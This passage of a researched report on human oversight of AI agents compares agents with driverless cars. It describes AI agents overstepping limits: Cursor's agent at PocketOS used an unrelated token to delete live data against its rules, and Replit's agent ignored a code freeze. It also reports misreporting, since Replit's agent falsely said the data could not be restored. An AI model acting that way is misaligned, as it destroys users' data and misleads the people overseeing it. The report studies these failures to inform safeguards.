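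The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review.

This looks more like overload than a considered decision that human review was no longer needed, although the company later began sending some changes through AI review and auto-approval. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But counting reversals can miss outages, security holes and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company had no limits on its AI budget and strong pressure from its leaders, so it probably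 went further than most.

### What companies report about themselves

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. These figures show how widely companies use agents but not how much oversight they give up, because a company can scale agents that ask permission for every action. Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs and gave a role, about 72% were executives or senior managers, who may not know what their staff allow agents to do.

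Surveys conflict on how much people permit AI agents to do. A July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, backed in part by Amazon Web Services, found that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. Fortune (2025) reports that 39% restricted them to supervised uses or work outside the core business. *Bounded Autonomy*, research by the software marketplace G2, found that 77% require human approval for sensitive work and that 54% called risk and liability the biggest constraint on scaling AI.

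By contrast, *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share of organisations requiring a human to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share letting agents take such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. These figures come from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems and so benefits if customers worry about agents. Some of the change may come from a different mix of respondents, unless the same organisations answered both times.

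G2's "sensitive work" and JumpCloud's "high-risk actions" may not mean the same thing, so averaging their figures would be a mistake. Neither company is a neutral observer, either. Even if G2's 77% is right, it refers to a rule requiring approval, and the Claude Code figures show how little oversight such a rule can guarantee.

Consultancies report that many companies haven't set clear rules. Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as limits on which decisions an agent can make alone and real-time alerts for odd behaviour. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, only about a third of organisations rated themselves at level three or higher for governing agents. Both firms sell advice on this subject, but their findings are consistent with companies adopting agents faster than they decide how to supervise them.

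### Beyond software

Much of the detailed evidence comes from programming. Anthropic sampled about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and nearly half were in software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and colleagues can often review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. People in those fields may therefore be slower to trust agents, but they may also catch fewer mistakes once they do.

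Across that whole sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%). If irreversible actions were spread evenly, even at that low rate an agent that took a hundred actions per job would take an average of 0.8 irreversible actions per job. Anthropic saw each action in isolation and couldn't always tell real work from a test, so it doesn't know how many of the riskier actions, such as trading cryptocurrency or retrieving medical records, had real consequences.

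Company surveys suggest that agents are still uncommon in physical work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey's finding that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

Consumers have started to delegate too. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 16% of respondents worldwide said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and 10% said they had used agents to buy products. Respondents may have understood "without human intervention" differently, and someone who picked the product and let an agent fill in the order form might have answered yes. But a shopper who lets an agent choose the product has no colleague to review the purchase before the money is spent.

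## What has happened when AI agents acted without effective oversight?

Several people whose AI agents destroyed live data have publicly described what happened. Their accounts are good evidence of how such accidents unfold, but not of how often they happen, because nobody counted the jobs that went well and a firm that loses data may keep quiet about it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, its coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the job was routine until the agent hit a login mismatch.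 It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

To do that, the agent needed a token, which is a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data. One command deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same place.

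Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He complains that every Railway token carried full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some that worked only in one project or environment. He conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the most access. Both men may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens restrict the holder to certain projects or environments, but Crane wanted limits on the actions a token allows. A token restricted to the live project could probably still have deleted the live database.

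Crane doesn't mention testing the agent on jobs like this one. He relied on having paid for the best model and on written rules. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. A language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, so the list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The deletion itself is better evidence for Crane's main point, that rules in a prompt are only advice. He wants the systems that agents act on to enforce the limits.

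Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds, which left nobody time to step in.

The next morning was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, so the lasting loss was much smaller than it first appeared. PocketOS and the rental firms bore most of the disruption, but it also affected third parties, the people collecting cars. Crane had contacted a lawyer by the time he wrote his post.

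Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the person could undo the deletion. But deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. After the accident, Abdelwahab writes, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to those commands too and began delaying the deletion of backups.

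### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with Replit's agent by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in conversation and letting an agent write the code. After he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on the app, the agent deleted the live database.

SaaStr says the agent had direct access to live data because Replit used one database for both development and live use. Lemkin's team had assumed the databases were separate. Lemkin and Crane made much the same mistake, since neither meant to give an agent power over live data.

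Fortune (2025) describes the project as an experiment. Lemkin had no measured failure rate for the agent, but he had some warning that it was unreliable. He had ordered a "code freeze", a period in which nobody changes the code, and SaaStr says the agent kept making changes during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

Lemkin was therefore supervising the agent far more closely than someone who turns on auto-approval and leaves. His supervision didn't help because the freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it. As with Summer Yue's inbox, a person was paying attention but had no working stop command.

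The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it, so SaaStr lost time but kept its records. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if he had believed it and given up. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

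Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within 72 hours he also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Other measures included a one-click way to restore data and a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. A case involving Cursor's agent suggests that the doubt was reasonable. According to Crane, a user told the agent in December 2025 not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted that the product's planning mode had a critical bug.

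SaaStr now advises businesses to use such tools for prototypes and less important applications, and to give an agent more access only as it proves reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of restraint, but SaaStr recommended it only after an agent deleted a live database.

### OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and does whatever the user asks through messaging apps such as Signal. Users can connect it to their email, calendars and other accounts. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line.

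Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are files of written instructions for particular jobs. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry where people share them. The registry grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, when 78% of those listed had no stars or comments. About 85% of the skills that the researchers could analyse contained signs of powerful access, such as running commands or using passwords. That count is generous, because the researchers' software searched for patterns in the text and could treat a web address as a sign of network access.

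A skill without comments may also have no users. The most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, so more than half went to the rest. Even a large number of downloads doesn't establish a track record, because download counts don't include failures.

ClawHub also displays results from three automatic security scanners, but they disagreed on 38% of the skills all three had checked. To find out which was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers were looking for reasons for concern, so most of the missed skills may not have been malicious. The sample also came from only 276 skills that had not changed since March, so the scanners may do better or worse on the rest of the registry. Still, users who installed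 a skill because a scanner had cleared it were relying on a test that often missed problems.

How closely people watched OpenClaw is harder to establish. Its design assumes that only the owner can reach the agent. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying AI agents, cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. More than 15,000 of them had known flaws that would let an attacker run code on the machine. Some owners had exposed their agents deliberately, others by setting them up wrongly. These figures are second-hand, and an exposed agent hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. But an owner who doesn't know strangers can reach the agent is unlikely to be watching for them.

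The harms people have described vary. Yue lost control of her inbox. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore what it could do and later found it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. The news agency AFP found another profile on the same site that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent. Cisco's security researchers tested one skill and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. Most of these losses fall on the person who installed the agent, but an inbox also holds messages from other people, who never agreed to the risk.

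Some institutions held back. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. At about the same time, several Chinese local governments announced plans to build an industry around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was internally testing a product based on it.

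Xiong and Zhang found that the number of new skills peaked in March and had dropped to a fraction of that by May. People may have become more cautious, lost interest, or found that the skills they wanted already existed. OpenClaw's developers kept making it easier to install. The Register, a technology news site, found that version 2.0, released in August, still had its sealed-off environment for untrusted code disabled by default.

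### What agent makers disclose about testing

Before connecting an agent to anything important, a business will usually struggle to find out how often the agent fails. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used published documents and correspondence with developers to build what they describe as the first public database of agents in use. They found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety and risk management.

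Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and has separate categories for evaluation and safety. It lists what work people use agents for among the basic questions that still have no clear answer. This gap makes it harder to judge accidents as well as tests. Three deleted databases would be alarming if agents had done a thousand jobs but reassuring if they had done a billion, and outsiders can't tell which number is closer to the truth.

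Companies mention testing, but often in a form that customers can't use. When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it shouldn't have been possible and that Railway had tests for this. Abdelwahab writes that Railway continuously tests its own agent against real cases, but he gives no failure rate.

Crane would have learned little about his own risk from even excellent results for Railway's agent. The accident involved Cursor's software, Anthropic's model, an old route into Railway's system and a token that PocketOS had left in a file. Each company could have tested its own product thoroughly without trying that combination. Only PocketOS could have seen the whole arrangement, and it didn't know what the token could do.

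### What companies changed, and why

After the accidents at PocketOS and SaaStr, the companies that supplied the tools restricted what agents could reach or made their mistakes easier to undo. Neither Replit nor Railway suggested using agents less. Abdelwahab expects more of Railway's customers to let agents do most of the work, and Railway is building new ways for agents to connect. Crane notes that Railway had advertised one of these connections the day before his database disappeared.

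These are the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to rely on. Carlsmith can point out that the companies added the limits only after an accident, and that fixing one product doesn't protect the users of another. Replit began separating test data from live data in July 2025. Nine months later, PocketOS's agent crossed from a test environment to a live database. Such accidents also happen outside software firms. An agent with access to a live server wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

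Neither Replit nor Railway named liability as a reason for its changes. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", and Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had always wanted customers to be able to undo every action. Both companies acted within days of a customer's complaint spreading on social media, so the bad publicity probably mattered more than the prospect of a lawsuit. This can't be confirmed from their public statements, since a company that fears being sued has good reason not to say so. Replit's refund doesn't confirm it either, because a refund returns what the customer paid for the product, which may be far less than what the accident cost.

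Liability would also have had to give someone a reason to check what the agent could access before it acted. Neither Crane nor Lemkin knowingly accepted the risk of letting an agent act on live data, because neither knew that the agent could reach it. PocketOS could have looked up what its token allowed, but every other customer would have had to do the same. Railway already knew what the tokens allowed and could have protected all its customers with one change to its system.

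## How did self-driving cars come to drive without a human at the wheel?

A driverless taxi can kill someone in less time than PocketOS's agent took to delete a database, yet thousands now carry passengers on US streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US fleet. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. During those 11 years, it gathered the kind of evidence that Crane and Lemkin lacked when their agents reached live data.

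### How Waymo removed the driver

For most of those eleven years, Waymo's cars carried a safety driver, an employee who sat at the wheel and took over when the car made a mistake. Engineers could then replay the moment in simulation to see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. They also staged hazards on closed courses, because some dangerous situations are too rare on public roads to wait for.

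Simulation also let Waymo study crashes that its cars had never been in. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in a driver's place. According to Waymo, the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had to react. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which Waymo built.

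Waymo also compares its car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, a higher standard than the average motorist meets. Before releasing a new version, the company checks the results against its own pass criteria and writes a "safety case", a structured argument that no unreasonable risk remains.

No US federal agency licenses a car to drive itself. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether those vehicles can operate without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. A second state agency decides whether the operator can carry passengers for money. Arizona required much less. Uber moved its test cars there in December 2016, after California cancelled their registrations because the company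 hadn't applied for a permit.

Waymo started small in each city. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. The driverless cars stayed off freeways through 2024. By September 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten cities and was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

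A Waymo can still request information from a remote worker when it can't interpret a scene, but the car keeps doing the driving. No person could step in to stop it from hitting a cyclist, so the driving itself is unmonitored in the sense used here.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first, companies had to report even the lightest contact, so many of Waymo's reports are trivial. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo also publishes its mileage, which the law doesn't require, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate.

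### The test-mileage problem

In their first million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had two collisions serious enough that a human driver would typically have reported them to the police, according to Waymo (2023). A million miles is far too few to measure the rate of deaths, though, because human drivers rarely kill anyone over that distance either.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how many miles a driverless car would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, r, is about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A driverless car exactly that deadly would have a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of covering n miles without a death, which is very close to e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring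 this chance down to 5%. That requires rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/r, or about 275 million miles.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which also gave the upper bound on the failure rate after the dental firm's rehearsals. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance.

If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. A company can therefore learn a good deal about injuries from a small fleet, but it must put many cars on the road before it can measure the death rate.

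By this standard, driverless cars were little-tested for deaths when they first carried the public. After a million miles without a death, the death rate could still be as high as about 275 times the human one, by the rule of three. Waymo had good reasons to expect a far lower rate, including its simulations and years of driving with safety drivers, but weighing those reasons took judgement as well as counting.

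By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles. At the pace Waymo has reported, over 4 million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million in July, though not without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a Waymo. In both cases someone else hit the Waymo, but the figures for human drivers also include drivers who weren't at fault.

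The 275-million-mile target also depends on the human death rate used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which would lower the target to about 224 million miles. A better comparison would use roads like the ones Waymo drives on. For the years to 2024, Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. That rate, 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, is higher partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.

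On that benchmark, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had been in only one, it could claim with 95% confidence to be no worse than people, but two would leave it just short of that confidence level. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its percentages imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. It accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

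The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo's total combines several versions of its software and hardware. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would leave too few miles per version for reliable comparisons. The record is therefore better evidence for Waymo's process for approving releases than for the safety of its newest release.

### How strong are the crash comparisons?

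The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 93% fewer that injure a pedestrian. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions with injuries, at 48%. A self-driving car has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

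Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymos drive most. For injury crashes, they adjust for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human injury-crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

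The choice of area matters more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who use the whole urban area and add nothing for unreported crashes, get 1.27. Some weighting is reasonable because dense streets are more dangerous than suburbs, but two benchmarks for "human drivers in San Francisco" can differ more than fivefold. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury-crash rate there was 76% lower.

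Waymo's own researchers led the peer-reviewed studies behind its figures. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, although they too rely on Waymo's mileage. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They read reports of 977 incidents involving several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. After excluding incidents such as scrapes in car parks, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the rest.

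That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgements are subjective, and the paper had not yet passed peer review when IIHS released it in July 2026. Nearly half of the Waymos in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. The mix can show whether driverless cars have relatively more crashes of one type, but not how often they crash.

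Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to count liability claims rather than crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers would have had, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Claims reflect blame more closely than crash counts do, because people seldom claim against a driver they hit from behind. They also give a better idea of what the operator will have to pay. But the injury figure is based on two claims, compared with the roughly 26 Swiss Re expected, and injury claims can take years to settle.

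Some critics object that the comparisons measure new cars full of sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re's study partly addresses this objection by also comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's advantage shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

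Others think the average driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers that standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Infobae quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that overall figures can work as public relations and make unusual failures seem less serious. Federal investigators are examining a possible example, in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

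IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale. But he says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on Vasquez to brake.

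The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent about the automation. Uber had gone from two people to one in each test car a few months before the crash.

An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her case closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since Uber designed the arrangement that failed and Vasquez got the criminal record for failing to watch it. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and it sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

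Cruise, which General Motors owned, had already removed the safety driver when its car injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. A car driven by a human hit her first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then misidentified the type of collision and pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and never resumed its robotaxi service. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

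Outsiders might have had an earlier warning about Cruise if they had known how to interpret its crash record. Teoh and colleagues count 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that people might have reported to the police, against 16 for Waymo. Cruise released too little mileage data for them to calculate a crash rate, so they can't say whether its cars crashed more often per mile or just drove more miles.

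### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla sells driver-assistance systems, such as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that can steer, brake and accelerate but need the driver to keep watching. No regulator approved these cars for unmonitored driving, but some owners stopped watching anyway, much as users of coding agents stop reading prompts. In 2024, NHTSA finished an investigation of 956 crashes and described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

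In one such crash, in Florida in April 2019, George McGee bent down for his phone while using Autopilot. His Model S went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

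Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed it, asking the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. Groups with an obvious interest in the outcome disagreed about the verdict's effects. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that it could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

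The appeal is largely about who caused the crash. Benavides's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and was still asking the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

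### Tesla without a driver

Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, which opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. By autumn 2026 it covered parts of six US metropolitan areas, mostly on slower streets, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*. California still requires Tesla to put a safety driver in each car in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo's cars run without one. In September 2026, Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. It extended Cybercab rides to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

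NHTSA promptly opened an inquiry covering about 1,000 Cybercabs, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026). Federal standards require a foot control for the brakes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained an exemption for its own car without a steering wheel, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab complied with the standards. According to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its entire explanation confidential. NHTSA hasn't said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

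Tesla's driverless record is still short. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which the site wrote with AI and then edited, reports that Tesla claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. That is about 1% of the distance Kalra and Paddock's test requires for deaths. The lack of injuries would be encouraging if the conditions were comparable, but Tesla keeps these cars on slow streets and leaves out miles driven with safety monitors on board. Tesla had also reported a total of only about 2 million miles as of the end of September, so either its mileage jumped in two weeks or the two figures count different things.

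### Who pays when the car drives itself

With driver assistance, the law still treats the person at the wheel as the driver. After a crash, that person's insurer usually pays first, and the manufacturer pays only if the injured person can show that a defect or misleading marketing contributed. The Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible but put two thirds of the blame on McGee.

Waymo built its driverless taxi system, runs the fleet and chooses where it operates, so a pedestrian injured by one of its taxis has one obvious company to pursue. Waymo can still deny fault, and another motorist may have caused the crash, but it can't blame an inattentive user, as Tesla did, because its taxis have no driver. California also requires companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages before they can test on public roads.

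Tesla's next steps will make this arrangement less clear. It has invited some customers to buy Cybercabs for personal use, and says that from the second quarter of 2027 owners may be able to add their cars to its Robotaxi network in areas where the service already runs. An owner would then supply the car while Tesla controlled the service. If the owner neglected a worn tyre and the car crashed, both the owner and Tesla might be at fault.

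Some carmakers have offered to pay for damage that occurs while their system is driving. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later sold Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. The company said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused if the driver had followed the rules, such as taking over when asked. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automatic parking in China. Mercedes and BYD limited their promises to low speeds or narrow conditions, where a company can estimate its losses much more easily than it could for all driving.

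Britain has written a similar division of responsibility into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than the human average that Waymo uses as its benchmark. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a proper request. The Act also bans marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car is self-driving.

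An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well insurers will recover their costs. In Florida, Benavides's family was still defending its verdict more than seven years after the crash.

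## When does that kind of trust extend to less-tested AI agents?

Waymo's injury figures are convincing because outsiders know how far its cars have driven, on what kind of road, and how often people crash there. Companies rarely have comparable figures for an AI agent. Some agents do work, such as issuing airline refunds, that is enough like driving for a company to build such a record in a reasonable time. An agent with broad access to a company's systems usually doesn't do that kind of work, so the case for letting it act unmonitored has to rest mainly on how little damage it can do.

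### How an agent's work differs from driving

Driving is a narrow task that changes slowly, and Waymo made it narrower by keeping its driverless cars off freeways for years. But an agent's job can change in an afternoon. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that a model can use a new tool without being retrained, because each tool comes with a description that the model can use. An agent with a clean record of booking meetings can therefore start paying invoices the day it gets the tool to do so, even though it has no record of paying them.

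Results also vary when the job stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general office-style tasks and airline customer service, running each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, they score its consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Scores were low for all the models. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although most handled simulated tool failures well.

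Failures can be counted only if someone notices them. A car crash is usually obvious, but a wrong refund can go unnoticed for months. Poor logs add to the problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by stopping a car needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records failures but not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. A coding agent's log has the same flaw if it marks both a needless refusal and a deleted table as "failed". Blocked actions are also hard to assess, because someone has to work out whether a car that braked would have hit anything, or whether a command that a user refused would have done harm.

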